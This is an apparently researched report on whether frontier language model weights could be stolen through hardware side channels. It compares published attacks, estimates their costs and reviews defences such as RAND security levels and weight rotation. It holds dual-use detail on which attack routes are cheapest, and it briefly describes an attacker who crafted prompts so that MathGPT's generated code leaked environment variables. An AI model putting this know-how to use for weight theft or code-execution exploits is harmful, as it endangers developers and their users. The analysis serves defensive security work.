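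Memory traffic can reveal more, at least under assumptions that favor the attacker. Before the 2019 microcontroller attack, Hua and colleagues reverse-engineered two image classifiers, AlexNet and SqueezeNet, from memory accesses and timing. Batina and colleagues object that this attack needed a malicious circuit planted in the hardware, access to the original training data, and a chip that skips zeros to save work.

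No experiment described here recovered weights from a data-center accelerator such as NVIDIA's A100, H100 or B200, or from a group of Google's data-center TPUs. The nine weight-recovery attacks that Horváth and colleagues compare, including their own, involve six FPGAs, two microcontrollers and the Jetson GPUs. The closest case in the survey by Mohammadi and colleagues is Spy in the GPU-box, an attack in which a program on one GPU gathered information about a model on another by competing with it for cache space. The survey describes the result as "model information" and reports no recovered weights.

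Horváth and colleagues didn't test their method on data-center GPUs, but they expect it to extend to them, which is a reasonable guess. The main difference they see is that a large GPU has many more of the blocks that do the arithmetic, so an attacker might need several probes recording in parallel, at greater cost.

The table compares the main experiments on microcontrollers and GPUs.

| Experiment | Chip | Network | Weights recovered | Traces | What the attacker already had |
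|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | ARM Cortex-M3 microcontroller | Three small networks, one with about 278,800 weights | All, approximately | Up to about 50,000 | Known inputs and close access to the chip |
| BarraCUDA, Horváth and colleagues | Jetson Nano GPU | EfficientNet-B0 with random 16-bit weights | 9,564 parameters in two layers | Up to 20 million | Architecture, known inputs and a practice board |
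| BarraCUDA, Horváth and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano GPU | EfficientNet-B0 with random 8-bit weights | 316 parameters in one layer | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | Architecture, known inputs and a practice board |
| Kraken near field, Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano GPU with Tensor Cores | Two-layer convolutional network | 288, all of one layer | 100,000 to 300,000 on average, about 10,000 in the best example | Chosen inputs, mostly zeros |
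| Kraken far field, Horvath and colleagues | RTX 4090 GPU | Llama 3.2 1B | One of three targets ranked first | 2 million | Architecture, known inputs and the seven preceding weights |

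## Whether weight recovery scales to a frontier model

The simplest argument against copying a frontier model through a side channel is that collecting the traces would take too long. In Kraken, Horvath and colleagues used 2 million traces to target three weights with an antenna. If each of the 1.05 trillion weights in a model like Mistral Large 4 needed its own 2 million traces, the attacker would need about 2 × 10¹⁸. Assuming one trace per token and 20 milliseconds per token, collecting them would take 1.3 billion years.

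An attacker can reuse the same traces to recover one weight after another, so the time spent collecting them should not be multiplied by the number of weights. This works because a chip uses a great many weights to produce one token, and a single trace contains some signal from all of them. In BarraCUDA, Horváth and colleagues spent ten days collecting traces from the Jetson Nano and another day or two aligning them, so that each step of the calculation fell at the same point in every trace. They did this only once, and each 16-bit weight then took about six minutes of computing. If 2 million traces were enough for a whole frontier model, an attacker could collect them in about 11 hours.

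A range from 11 hours to 1.3 billion years isn't much help, but it narrows if we look at four requirements separately. The attacker has to record enough traces, do enough computing to turn them into weights, and get a signal from every chip that holds part of the model. He also has to keep his errors small, because he uses the weights he recovers first to find the rest.

### Computation

Correlation analysis tests every guess against every trace, so a rough count of the work is:

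operations = weights × guesses per weight × traces

Horvath and colleagues averaged their 2 million traces down to 4,000. The number of guesses depends on what the chip lets the attacker see. In their Llama test, the register they targeted received the sum of eight products:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈

An attacker who wants w₈ can treat the first seven products as one unknown number. The chip holds that number in 32 bits, so it has at most 2³² possible values. The weight has only 5,106 plausible values. Trying every combination would take about 2⁴⁴, or 18 trillion, guesses for each weight.

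For 1.05 trillion weights and 4,000 averaged traces, the total is about 7 × 10²⁸ operations. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known training run. Recovering the weights this way would take about 150 times as much computing as training Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that the training run cost $490 million and used 246 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips, but warns that both figures are based on vague public statements from xAI. At the same price per operation, the attack would cost more than $70 billion, far more than training a model.

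If the attacker already knows the other seven weights in the sum, he can calculate their products, leaving only the 5,106 guesses. The total falls to about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. At the rate Epoch's figures imply, one H100 could do this in about ten and a half hours, for roughly $20.

The two totals differ by a factor of more than 3 billion. The difference depends on whether the attacker can observe the running totals as the products are added, not on the size of the model. If the Tensor Core adds one product at a time and each running total leaks, the attacker can find the first weight, use it to find the second, and continue through the whole model, which gives the lower total. If nothing observable changes until all eight products have been added, the attacker can't first recover the seven weights that would make the eighth easier to find. Horvath and colleagues left open which of these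 is true of Tensor Cores.

Even the more demanding method requires control over individual inputs, which a language model doesn't normally allow. The attacker has to vary the input to the target weight while holding the sum of the other seven products constant. But the embedding layer, which turns each token into a fixed list of numbers, sets all eight inputs at once. An attacker who can only send prompts would have to guess all eight weights together, which is computationally infeasible.

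| What the attacker has to guess | Guesses | Operations for 1.05 trillion weights | Compared with training Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit weight, with the other seven known | 5,106 per weight | 2 × 10¹⁹ | One part in 23 million |
| One 16-bit weight and the sum of the other seven products | 2⁴⁴ per weight | 7 × 10²⁸ | About 150 times as much |
| Eight 16-bit weights together | 5 × 10²⁹ per group of eight | 2 × 10⁴⁴ | About 5 × 10¹⁷ times as much |
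| Eight 4-bit weights together | 2³² per group of eight | 2 × 10²⁴ | Less than half of 1% |

The last row should worry defenders most. If an operator stores weights in 4 bits and the software expands them to 16 bits just before multiplying, each weight still has only 16 possible values. An attacker could test every combination of eight weights for about $2 million, without holding any input constant. The attacker would also need the scaling factors that the compressed weights share, and guessing those would add to the cost.

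However, a chip that multiplies compressed numbers directly may add more products at once. The 16-bit instruction in Kraken adds eight products and the 8-bit instruction can add 16, so in both cases a result can depend on 128 bits of unknown weights. If a 4-bit instruction added 32 products, its result would also depend on 128 bits, and the attacker's search would again be impossible.

All of these counts underestimate the attacker's work, because they allow one operation per guess per trace and assume he knows exactly when each weight leaks. Measured speeds are much slower. In BarraCUDA, recovering an 8-bit weight took five minutes of computing, even though it had only 256 possible values. At that pace, 1.05 trillion weights would take about 10 million years on one copy of the researchers' setup, or ten years on a million copies. Horváth and colleagues point out that the work divides easily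 among machines, and they conclude that well-resourced attackers could recover models of moderate size. A better program would surely take less than five minutes per weight, but an attacker should still expect to pay more than the $20 minimum.

### Measurement

One set of traces can be used to recover many weights, but the number is limited because a receiver can pick up only so much information per second, a maximum called the channel capacity. Horvath and colleagues used a radio with a bandwidth of 2 megahertz. If the signal were as strong as the noise, it could receive at most 2 million bits per second, and collecting the 4.2 trillion bits of a 4-bit copy would take at least about 24 days. If the signal were a millionth as strong as the noise, the limit would be about 3 bits per second, and collection would take at least about 46,000 years.

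Both ratios are assumptions. Horvath and colleagues don't report the ratio they achieved, but the modest results of their antenna test suggest the signal was very weak. The radio's narrow bandwidth also limited the measurements. The chip's clock ticked about 2.6 billion times a second, so each independent reading blended the activity of about 1,300 ticks.

A probe held at the chip can pick up more bits per second than the radio because it covers a wider band. The probe in Kraken's close-range attack covers frequencies up to 3 gigahertz, a band about 1,500 times as wide as the radio's. The table gives the shortest possible time to receive 4.2 trillion bits at three assumed signal-to-noise ratios.

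| Receiver | Signal equal to noise | Signal a thousandth of noise | Signal a millionth of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna and radio, 2 megahertz | 24 days | 46 years | 46,000 years |
| Probe at the chip, 3 gigahertz | 23 minutes | 11 days | 31 years |

Even at these minimum times, a frontier model's size nearly rules out recovering its weights with a single narrow-band antenna and a weak signal. Size alone doesn't rule out a set of close-range probes, so any case against them has to rely on the attack's other difficulties.

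The attacker also needs the numbers on the chip to stay the same while he records. A developer who replaces the model every few months sets a deadline, and there may be a way to set a much tighter one. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied a defense that keeps changing the weights without changing what the model does. An attention layer, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, uses two matrices, W_Q and W_K, whose combined effect depends only on their product. The operator can multiply one by a matrix O and the other by the transposed inverse of O, and the effects cancel:

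(O⁻ᵀW_Q)ᵀ(OW_K) = W_QᵀW_K

Brown and colleagues found that this doesn't stop a thief who copies files over the network, because he can bring the scrambled matrices back into a standard form afterwards. A side-channel attacker has to combine many traces before he has any matrices to unscramble, and if the operator changes O often enough, those traces come from computations on different numbers. The defense would cover only some of the weights, and Brown and colleagues didn't test it against side channels, but it looks more promising there than against the network theft they studied.

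### Chips, experts and other people's prompts

Even on the small Jetson board in Kraken, some of the arithmetic blocks leaked only some of the weights. Horvath and colleagues note that one block could in theory have leaked all of them, since each block used every weight in their tiny layer. They expect larger models to need probes over more blocks. When an operator slices every matrix across eight chips, a probe over one chip can pick up at most about an eighth of the model. If the operator keeps the slices in the same place, the attacker could move one probe from chip to chip, but the measurement would take eight times as long.

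Mixture-of-experts models complicate weight recovery because most of their weights are unused for any given token. In Mistral Large 4, each expert handles one token in 32 on average if the work is evenly spread, so an attacker who wants 2 million observations of every expert needs about 64 million tokens. The attacker also can't choose an expert directly, because the model's router, a small set of weights in each layer, determines which experts handle each token. He has to recover the router before he can predict which experts it will select.

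Buying the tokens is the easy part of the attack. At Mistral's price of $0.70 per million input tokens, 64 million would cost about $45. But a popular service runs many copies of a model, and the attacker's requests could go to any of them. If there were 1,000 copies and the attacker had probes on one, he would need 64 billion tokens, which would cost about $45,000. A state could easily afford this, though the developer might notice.

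Other customers' prompts hinder the attack more. Suppose the attacker's request is one of 64 in a batch, and every request contributes equally to the variation in the signal. If he knows only his own input, his prediction will correlate with the signal only an eighth as strongly as it would if he knew all 64, because the correlation falls with the square root of the batch size. He therefore needs 64 times as many traces, which makes the attack much harder but not impossible. He might avoid this by filling the whole batch himself when few other customers are using the server.

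This problem did not arise in the published experiments because the researchers supplied every input. Even then, collecting and aligning the traces for BarraCUDA's batches of 16 took five days instead of two.

An attacker might try to learn the other prompts through a second side channel. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes recovering output tokens and user prompts from the electromagnetic signal of a language model running on a local device. The attack targets the model's last matrix multiplication, which scores every possible next token. But it's a profiling attack, meaning the attacker practices beforehand, and nobody outside the developer can practice on a frontier model whose weights are secret. A local device also usually serves one person at a time, so separating 64 overlapping prompts on a data-center chip would be much harder.

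A closed model adds another obstacle at the first layer. Meta publishes the table that turns Llama's tokens into numbers, but a closed model's table is secret, so an attacker who chooses the prompt still doesn't know the numbers that the chip multiplies.

### Errors that carry forward

The best recent result on exact recovery comes from a very small target. Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (*Guess My Weight*, 2026) recovered all 32 bits of one weight in a 67-weight network running on a 7.37 MHz microcontroller. They first recorded 50,000 traces from the same board while it ran 500 random versions of the network, to learn how power draw changed with the result of multiplying a weight by its input. They then loaded the target network and attacked the first weight of its first layer, whose input they chose.

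Fillo and colleagues reduced the computation needed to recover a 32-bit weight by testing fewer than 64,000 of its about 4.3 billion possible values. They began with values 0.0001 apart between −2 and 2, predicting only the most significant bits of the product. They then searched the six best regions more finely and compared exact 32-bit values only at the end. The attack succeeded 99% of the time with 171 traces and every time with 263 or more.

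This search can't make the 44-bit case feasible by itself, because it requires observing the result of a single multiplication in isolation. It does show that an attacker with such a signal doesn't necessarily need many guesses, even when there are many possible values.

Some errors in the recovered weights are harmless, like the tiny rounding errors in the 2019 microcontroller attack. But in Fillo and colleagues' experiment, the strongest wrong candidates were the true weight divided by 2, 4, 16 or 256. In floating-point format, these numbers differ from the true weight only in a few bits that set the scale, so their products give almost the same power readings. The negative of the true weight was also among the six final candidates. With one particular ordering of the traces, the attack kept returning the weight divided by 256 until it had processed 446 traces.

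If an attack recovered 99% of a trillion weights correctly, about 10 billion would still be wrong. The copy would work well if those errors were all tiny, but it might not work at all if many of the weights had the wrong sign or were half the right size. Errors would also spread during the extraction, because wrong weights in one layer spoil the attacker's predictions for the next. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) lists this error propagation among the known limits of earlier side-channel attacks.

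The attacker should be able to tell when he has recovered a layer badly, because no guess in the next layer will match the traces well. He can then collect more traces. He may also be able to tolerate small errors in his inputs by predicting only the upper bits of each product, as Fillo and colleagues did in the first stage of their search. But they attacked only a first-layer weight, so they didn't have to deal with errors from earlier layers. The 2019 microcontroller attack recovered entire networks, the largest with fewer than 300,000 weights. It isn't known how quickly errors would build up through the dozens of layers of a large language model, and they could make the attack fail even if the other three difficulties turned out to be manageable.

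### Settling for less than the whole model

A thief doesn't need the weights at full precision, and 4 bits per weight may be more than enough. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open language model with 1.5 billion weights, to 1.15 bits per weight and then retrained it on a billion tokens. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. Random weights given the same retraining scored 25.6%, about the score from guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed weights rather than the retraining.

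Compression worked less well on the larger Qwen2-7B, whose score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight and to 65.5% at 3 bits. Brown and colleagues retrained this model on only 50 million tokens, which may explain much of the difference. They suggest that a 70-billion-weight Llama model might compress to a tenth of a bit per weight, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals and didn't test how well the compressed model worked.

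This research is seriously limited as evidence about side channels because Brown and colleagues assume a thief who has already broken into the server, can read all the weights, and compresses them there before smuggling them out. A side-channel attacker can't compress the weights before they leak. He can only stop measuring once his estimates are precise enough, which these experiments suggest might take fewer than 4 bits per weight. At 1.15 bits per weight, the antenna's 24 days would fall to 7 and its 46,000 years to about 13,000, which makes no important difference.

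Compression by the operator also leaks a little information. As Horvath and colleagues explain, an operator usually sets the scale for a block of weights so that the largest weight lands on the largest available value. The attacker therefore knows one value in every block before starting, but not where in the block it sits, so this saves little work.

A thief might instead steal part of a model, but there is little evidence that this would be useful. Brown and colleagues assume that an incomplete copy is far less valuable than a full one, and the closest thing to a test is an experiment they ran for another purpose. They took scrambled attention weights from one layer of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, inserted them into a 0.5-billion-weight model from the same family, and got the layer working again within tens of training steps. Relearning the full model from scrambled layers, without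 the smaller model, was much harder. So a stolen layer may have some value to someone who already has a closely related model, but a thief who wants a closed frontier model usually doesn't have one.

Adapters are a much better target. When a company adapts an open model with LoRA, it leaves the original matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, and B and A are 16 numbers wide, the adapter has about 131,000 weights, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. Recovering a whole adapter of 10 million weights would take about 7 × 10²³ operations, even if each weight took 2⁴⁴ guesses. That would cost around $700,000 at the price per operation of Grok 4's training. Horvath and colleagues argue on these grounds that adapter theft could be feasible for an attacker with enough computing resources.

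The attacker's task depends on whether the operator keeps the adapter separate or merges it into the base model. According to *PHLoRA* (2025), a paper on making adapters from fully retrained models, operators can do either, and separate adapters let one server handle hundreds or thousands of customers. If the adapter is separate, the chip multiplies by its small matrices directly, so the attacker can target them, although a batch may mix requests that use different customers' adapters. Merging changes every weight in the adapted matrices, but the attacker knows the original values and, if the changes are small, needs to try only values close to them. He also knows the embedding table, which removes one of the obstacles that a closed model presents.

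Adapter theft is therefore the most plausible large-model attack of this kind, but it remains untested. Horvath and colleagues targeted ordinary base-model weights in Llama 3.2 1B, and the embedding layer is still an obstacle for their method. An adapter is also useless without its base model, so a thief gains little from stealing its small matrices if a frontier developer keeps the base model secret.

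The least demanding plan is to collect coarse information about a model through a side channel and use it to train an imitation. The clearest example is *DeepSteal* (2021), which used Rowhammer, a technique that normally corrupts memory, to read some of the bits of a victim model's weights. These bits narrowed the range in which each weight could lie. The researchers then trained a substitute model with a penalty that kept its weights close to those ranges. The victim models were image classifiers, which are far smaller than a frontier model.

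Other attacks have used less information about the network. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), the paper behind the power-cable experiment, used a network's recovered structure to train a copy and to craft inputs that fooled the original. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes an attack that recovered the structure of a small network with binary weights from its electromagnetic signal and combined this with ordinary model extraction. On Computer Architecture Today, Rakin suggests, as a goal for future research, that attackers could also try to recover the sign of each weight.

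Coarse facts about a frontier model as a whole, such as its layer sizes or the share of weights that are zero, take very few bits, and an attacker may well be able to get them. They would save an imitator some trial and error, but he would still have to do nearly all of the training himself. The partial bits in DeepSteal helped much more because they contained information about individual weights. In a trillion-weight model, learning just the sign of every weight would mean extracting about a trillion bits, a quarter of what a complete 4-bit copy requires.

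## Who could get close enough to measure or share the hardware

To probe a frontier developer's chips, an attacker has to reach a server, open it, and keep it running while taking measurements. BarraCUDA could take measurements for days because its researchers owned the boards. A stranger could do none of these steps in a guarded data center, and even an employee would find most of them difficult.

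### Probes in a guarded server room

Cooling is a serious obstacle. The small Jetson boards use so little power that a fan is enough, but a data-center accelerator draws hundreds of watts and sits under a large heat sink or a liquid-cooled metal plate. A fan can't replace either, so the attacker can't expose the silicon as the researchers did.

An attacker might put the probe beside the chip, since Horváth and colleagues got good results with a probe placed between the capacitors of the power circuit. On a server board, the attacker would have to find a similar spot among several tightly packed accelerators. He would probably need to pull the server out of its rack first, and the operator would see it go offline.

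Stealing the server wouldn't help, because a side channel works only while the chip is computing with the weights. The attacker needs the server to stay in place and keep serving the model. But guards can fail to keep intruders out. RAND describes a robbery at a Chicago data facility, its fourth break-in in two years, in which the attackers incapacitated a guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of equipment.

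RAND's benchmarks describe the protection a developer needs against increasingly capable attackers. At SL2, guards admit only authorized people and the site logs its visitors. RAND considers an ordinary cloud provider's data center sufficiently guarded for this level. SL3 goes further:

- Every route from a public space to the machines passes at least two locked entryways or manned checkpoints, at all times.
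- The developer or a high-end security firm runs the physical security, instead of the building's owner.
- Staff sweep the premises for intruders frequently, for example every hour.
- Staff search meticulously for unauthorized devices, for example every month.

RAND also wants testers to try to break in.

An hourly sweep would make it very hard to stand beside a rack with an oscilloscope, but a monthly search for devices would leave time to use a hidden recorder. BarraCUDA's largest set of traces would take about 13 days to collect, so someone who managed to install a recorder unnoticed the day after one search could finish before the next. A developer worried about side channels should probably search more often than once a month.

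RAND designed SL3 to stop criminal groups and insiders, but states are the attackers most likely to use a side channel. To stop stronger attackers, RAND adds a ban at SL4 on devices near the hardware that stores the weights, and at SL5 it adds supervision of everyone who enters.

### People with a reason to be there

A data center has to let people in to replace failed parts, service the cooling and clean the floors. RAND warns that a visitor can be a threat even if his job has nothing to do with the sensitive machines, as long as it gets him into the room. In one example, attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keystroke recorders at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

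States go to greater lengths to gain access. Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to press reports that RAND cites, the attackers attacked five of the plant's vendors and set up several front companies to get a single mechanic inside. The mechanic allegedly plugged in a USB device.

A janitor or mechanic can plant a keylogger or USB stick in moments. Fitting a probe inside a server takes much longer, and the probe then has to stay in exactly the same position for days, so someone with only a few minutes in the room would do better to plant a device that steals passwords. An employee who can copy the weight files doesn't need a probe either.

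Technicians who open servers as part of their job are best placed to use a hardware side channel, and on rented machines they often work for the cloud operator. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI systems, that the owner of a computing platform may control its privileged software and also have physical access to the hardware. A developer who rents from a cloud provider has to either trust the provider with both or use hardware that limits what the provider can see.

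A host government can order the operator to let its agents in. RAND says developers will find it significantly harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. A government can also use force. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

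Checkpoints and sweeps offer little protection against a government like that. But seizing the building might not give it the weights. If the developer stores them encrypted and keeps the key elsewhere, the developer can refuse to start the model again. The government would then have plenty of time with the hardware but no running computation to measure. It would do better to cooperate quietly with the operator while the developer's service kept running.

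### Sensors built into supplied equipment

An equipment supplier could avoid the checkpoints by delivering a server with a sensor already inside. RAND gives several precedents for tampering with supplied equipment. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades had access to classified information from dozens of countries. China has allegedly attacked hardware supply chains to reach the servers of leading American companies. Documents reported in 2013 indicated that American spy agencies planned to place millions of implants, some physical and some digital.

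These cases show that states can corrupt a supply chain, but not that they can recover weights with an implanted sensor. Such an implant would have to handle a lot of data. Horváth and colleagues took 10 billion readings per second, and saw no leakage when they sampled at less than half that rate. At 5 billion readings per second and one byte per reading, a trace lasting a thousandth of a second takes up 5 megabytes, so 20 million such traces would take up 100 terabytes. A small implant couldn't store that much, and sending it out would create a lot of suspicious traffic.

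The implant could process the signal itself or record only a narrow band of frequencies, as Kraken's radio did. Either would greatly reduce the data, but a narrow band carries less information about the weights. The attacker would still have to match each trace to the inputs the chip was processing.

A supplier willing to take this risk could put the implant on a connection that carries the weights themselves, such as a memory or network link. If that link weren't encrypted, the implant could copy them without correlation analysis.

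At SL3, RAND recommends buying all hardware from suppliers reviewed for security and avoiding companies accused of espionage. Any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must match the developer's own security. RAND extends this even to air conditioners. Attackers once got into the network of the American retailer Target through its heating and cooling system and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers.

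### Antennas, metal cases and neighboring chips

An attacker with an antenna doesn't have to open the server, but Kraken's antenna test used one graphics card in a desktop computer with a glass side. A data-center accelerator normally sits in a metal case inside a metal rack, beside many others doing similar work.

Metal blocks radio waves, but a server case needs openings for air and cables. By a common engineering rule, an opening shorter than half a wavelength weakens the field passing through it by a factor of about λ/2L, where λ is the wavelength and L is the opening's longest dimension. Kraken's signal had a wavelength of about 12 centimetres. A ventilation hole 5 millimetres across would reduce the field to about 1/12 and the power to about 1/140.

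Distance weakens the signal too. In open air, moving the antenna from 1 metre to 10 cuts the received power by a factor of 100. If the noise stays the same, the number of traces the attacker needs rises by the same factor. The table applies this to Kraken's 2 million traces, again assuming one trace every 20 milliseconds.

| Position of the antenna | Traces needed | Recording time |
|---|---|---|
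| 1 metre, glass in between, as tested | 2 million | 11 hours |
| 10 metres, glass in between | 200 million | 46 days |
| 1 metre, behind metal with one 5-millimetre hole | 270 million | 2 months |
| 10 metres, behind the same metal | 27 billion | 17 years |

All of these would only reproduce Kraken's result, which identified one weight out of three. The estimates are also rough. A real case has many holes, which together leak more of the signal than one hole, and power and network cables can carry signals out. But walls and neighboring racks would weaken the signal further.

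Neighboring chips add noise. If signals from a hundred other accelerators doing unrelated work reached the antenna as strongly as the target's, the attacker could need up to about a hundred times as many traces. Tuning the radio to the target's clock frequency might isolate its signal, but the signals would overlap unless that frequency differed from the others' by more than the radio's 2-megahertz bandwidth.

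Kraken's test included neither a server rack nor competing accelerators, so it can't show which of these effects would matter most. That would require measuring the signal in a working data center. Until then, an antenna outside the building looks like the least promising way to recover weights. An antenna hidden inside a neighboring rack is more promising, but the attacker would again have to get past the guards and device searches.

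### Sharing a machine with the victim

A co-located attacker avoids these physical obstacles by running a program on the victim's machine. The best-known attempt to extract weights this way is *DeepSteal*, which turned Rowhammer into a way to read memory. It relies on memory cells that flip easily, but only when the cells directly above and below them hold the opposite value.

Suppose the attacker owns a memory cell that holds a 0 and flips easily to 1. He arranges for the victim's data to land in the row above it and puts a 1 of his own in the row below. He then accesses both neighboring rows repeatedly. If his cell flips, the victim's bit was a 1; otherwise it was a 0. He learns the bit without reading or changing the victim's memory.

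Only a few bits of the victim's data sit next to suitable cells at any time, so the attacker has to keep moving the data. The attacker fills most of the computer's memory, which forces the operating system to move the victim's data to disk, and then frees selected pages in a chosen order. When the victim's program next needs its weights, the operating system loads them into those pages, because Linux reuses the most recently freed pages first. This method requires the attacker's program to run on the same processor core as the victim's.

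The main target was ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million 8-bit weights, running on a desktop Intel processor with 8 gigabytes of older DDR3 memory. The attacker knew the network's architecture and had about 8% of its training images. After 4,000 rounds over 10.4 days, the attacker had about 90% of the top bits, which give each weight's sign, and used them to train a substitute. It classified 88.65% of the test images correctly, compared with 93.16% for the original and 72.68% for a substitute trained on the same images without the leaked bits.

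This attack would be a very slow way to copy a frontier model. A longer version that tried to read every bit took 17.3 days and recovered 55% to 63% of the weights in full. Even if it had recovered all 88 million bits in that time, reading 4.2 trillion bits at the same rate would take more than 2,000 years. An attacker with access to a thousand machines running the same model could divide the work and finish in a little over two years, if the developer didn't change the weights first.

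*DeepSteal* also reports results for VGG-11, a classifier with 132 million weights, but those results use recovery rates measured on ResNet-18. They show how well a larger network trains from leaked bits, but not how long the leak would take.

A more basic problem is that *DeepSteal* attacked a model running on an ordinary processor, with its weights in main memory, whereas a frontier model's weights sit in the accelerators' own memory while it runs. An attack would have to work on that memory.

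Letting strangers run programs on the same accelerator is risky for a different reason. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability disclosed in January 2024 that let one program on a GPU read data another had left in the chip's memory, possibly including weights. The attacker reads the data directly, so this isn't a side channel, and a software update can fix it.

### An operator who watches encrypted memory

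Confidential computing is supposed to let a developer use a cloud provider's machines without trusting the provider. The hardware encrypts the workload's memory, so the provider sees only encrypted data. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu et al., 2024) showed that this data can still reveal a good deal about a neural network.

Their attack exploits the way AMD's SEV, a confidential-computing feature for server processors, encrypts memory. For a value v stored at address a, it computes a mask m from the address and produces the ciphertext c:

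c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m

P is the encryption function, and ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit, giving a 1 wherever they differ. The formula contains nothing random, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The operator can see when a program has overwritten a value with an identical one, but can't read v.

A neural network writes to the same memory addresses repeatedly, and the pattern of repeats depends partly on its weights. The pattern doesn't contain enough information to calculate every weight, so Yuan and colleagues trained a second neural network to turn it into a new set of weights that does the same job. The attacker needs to know the general kind of input the victim model takes, such as chest X-rays, but doesn't need to know its architecture or send it any queries.

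Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights that imitated their target models but were not exact copies. The weights were 77% to 97% accurate on test data. The targets included ResNets and transformers, the type of network behind language models, on image recognition and similar tasks.

The method doesn't extend easily to a frontier language model. If the attacker doesn't know how many categories the victim chooses between, the method builds a separate yes-or-no model for each one and needs at least one observed run per category. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000, so the method could require over 100,000 separate models, which together would still predict only single tokens. The attacker also observes the main processor's memory, while a frontier model does most of its arithmetic on accelerators.

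Researchers have since used the same kind of ciphertext pattern to recover a network's inputs. TDXRay (2026), another attack on inputs, reconstructs users' prompts word for word from virtual machines protected by Intel's confidential computing, according to Unmitigated Risk, a security practitioner's blog. The attack works by monitoring how the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, uses the processor's cache.

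Stealing prompts could help an attacker steal the weights, because he needs fewer traces from a probe if he knows the other prompts in the batch. He would still have to place the probe and solve the other problems of weight recovery, but combining prompt theft with probing is more worrying than either attack alone.

### Machines dedicated to one developer

RAND says that, from SL3 upward, devices holding weights or their encryption keys must not share a machine with less secure applications or with other organizations. This rules out the attacker that *DeepSteal* assumes, because no outsider can rent space beside the victim. The measure is also fairly cheap for a frontier developer, because a trillion-weight model fills several accelerators by itself and leaves little spare room to rent out.

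Yuan and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the host. The operator of a dedicated machine has that control even if the developer is the only customer using it. To guard against the operator, the developer would have to own the machines or be able to rely on confidential computing that doesn't leak in this way.

Outsiders can also get code run through the model, because many AI services let a model write and run programs. RAND cites MathGPT, an application that used GPT-3 to turn users' questions into Python code. An attacker worded his questions so that the generated code gave him access to the application's environment variables, settings that often include passwords. If a developer runs such code on the machines that hold the weights, any user could become a co-located attacker. Developers can avoid this by running the code on separate machines.

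Banerjee and colleagues sketch how an attack might combine these steps. A malicious prompt triggers a bug in a software library, the bug makes the program repeatedly access certain rows of memory, and Rowhammer then flips bits in the model's weights. The attacker in their example corrupts the model instead of copying it, but he starts with only the ability to send a prompt.

Smaller companies that rent only part of a machine will probably keep sharing hardware the longest. The blog Unmitigated Risk explains why their position is difficult. Intel designed SGX, its earlier form of confidential computing, for single-user desktop tasks such as protecting films from copying. Cloud providers then used it on servers where strangers share caches and other parts of the processor, and researchers found one side channel after another. The blog describes Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as an exception, because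 Amazon built them for the cloud and gives each one dedicated resources.

### Weights installed on someone else's premises

Most of the obstacles to physical access disappear if a developer installs a closed model at a customer's site, because the customer owns the building, employs the guards and decides who opens the servers. RAND lists this arrangement, in which another organization runs the model independently, among the five main settings where developers need to protect weights.

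Without confidential computing, anyone with full control of the machine, including the customer, can copy the weights out of memory while the model runs, without using a side channel. Encrypting the files in storage doesn't prevent this, because the machine has to decrypt them before use.

The industry's answer is to let customers run a model on their own machines in a way that should prevent them and their administrators from reading its weights. In March 2026, NVIDIA published a design for what it calls zero-trust AI factories, which Unmitigated Risk describes as a way to protect weights on infrastructure that the model's owner doesn't control. The weights stay encrypted until the hardware proves through attestation that it is genuine, and a separate service then releases the decryption key.

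A near-field attack makes the most sense in that situation. A hostile customer could fill every batch with his own prompts to remove the noise from other users. He could buy identical accelerators to practice on, replace the cooling with a system that leaves room for a probe, and measure for months without worrying about guards. The only remaining obstacles would be those inside the computation.

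A developer can make the customer's work harder by sealing the hardware. IBM's 4758, a secure processor from the late 1990s, sat in an enclosure that erased its keys if someone opened it, drilled into it or exposed it to extreme temperatures. RAND recommends developing similar devices for AI models. Sealing eight hot accelerators is much harder than sealing one small processor, but even sealing only the cooling system and the power circuit would block the probe positions used in the published attacks.

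A foreign data center may fall anywhere between these two situations. If the developer runs the site with its own staff and guards, an attacker faces much the same barriers as at home. If a local company operates it, the developer depends on that company's technicians and suppliers, and on a government that can compel both. The developer's best protection may be to control what the site receives, either by keeping its most capable models at home or by holding the decryption keys in another country so it can cut the site off.

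Personal devices give the attacker the most access. Banerjee and colleagues note that an untrusted owner of a device at the edge of a network can dump its memory, use its debugging connections, or freeze its memory chips so that they keep their contents after the power goes off. These methods read the stored data directly and are usually much easier than measuring a side channel.

Developers who put a closed language model on a device can try to hide the weights in a protected part of the processor, but that part is too slow to run the whole model. According to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026), the mainstream solution is to keep control of the process in the protected part and send the heavy arithmetic to an untrusted GPU. The developer has to disguise the weights first. *Game of Arrows* (2025) found that the existing lightweight disguises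 share a serious vulnerability, so a thief might be able to recover the weights mathematically, without a probe.
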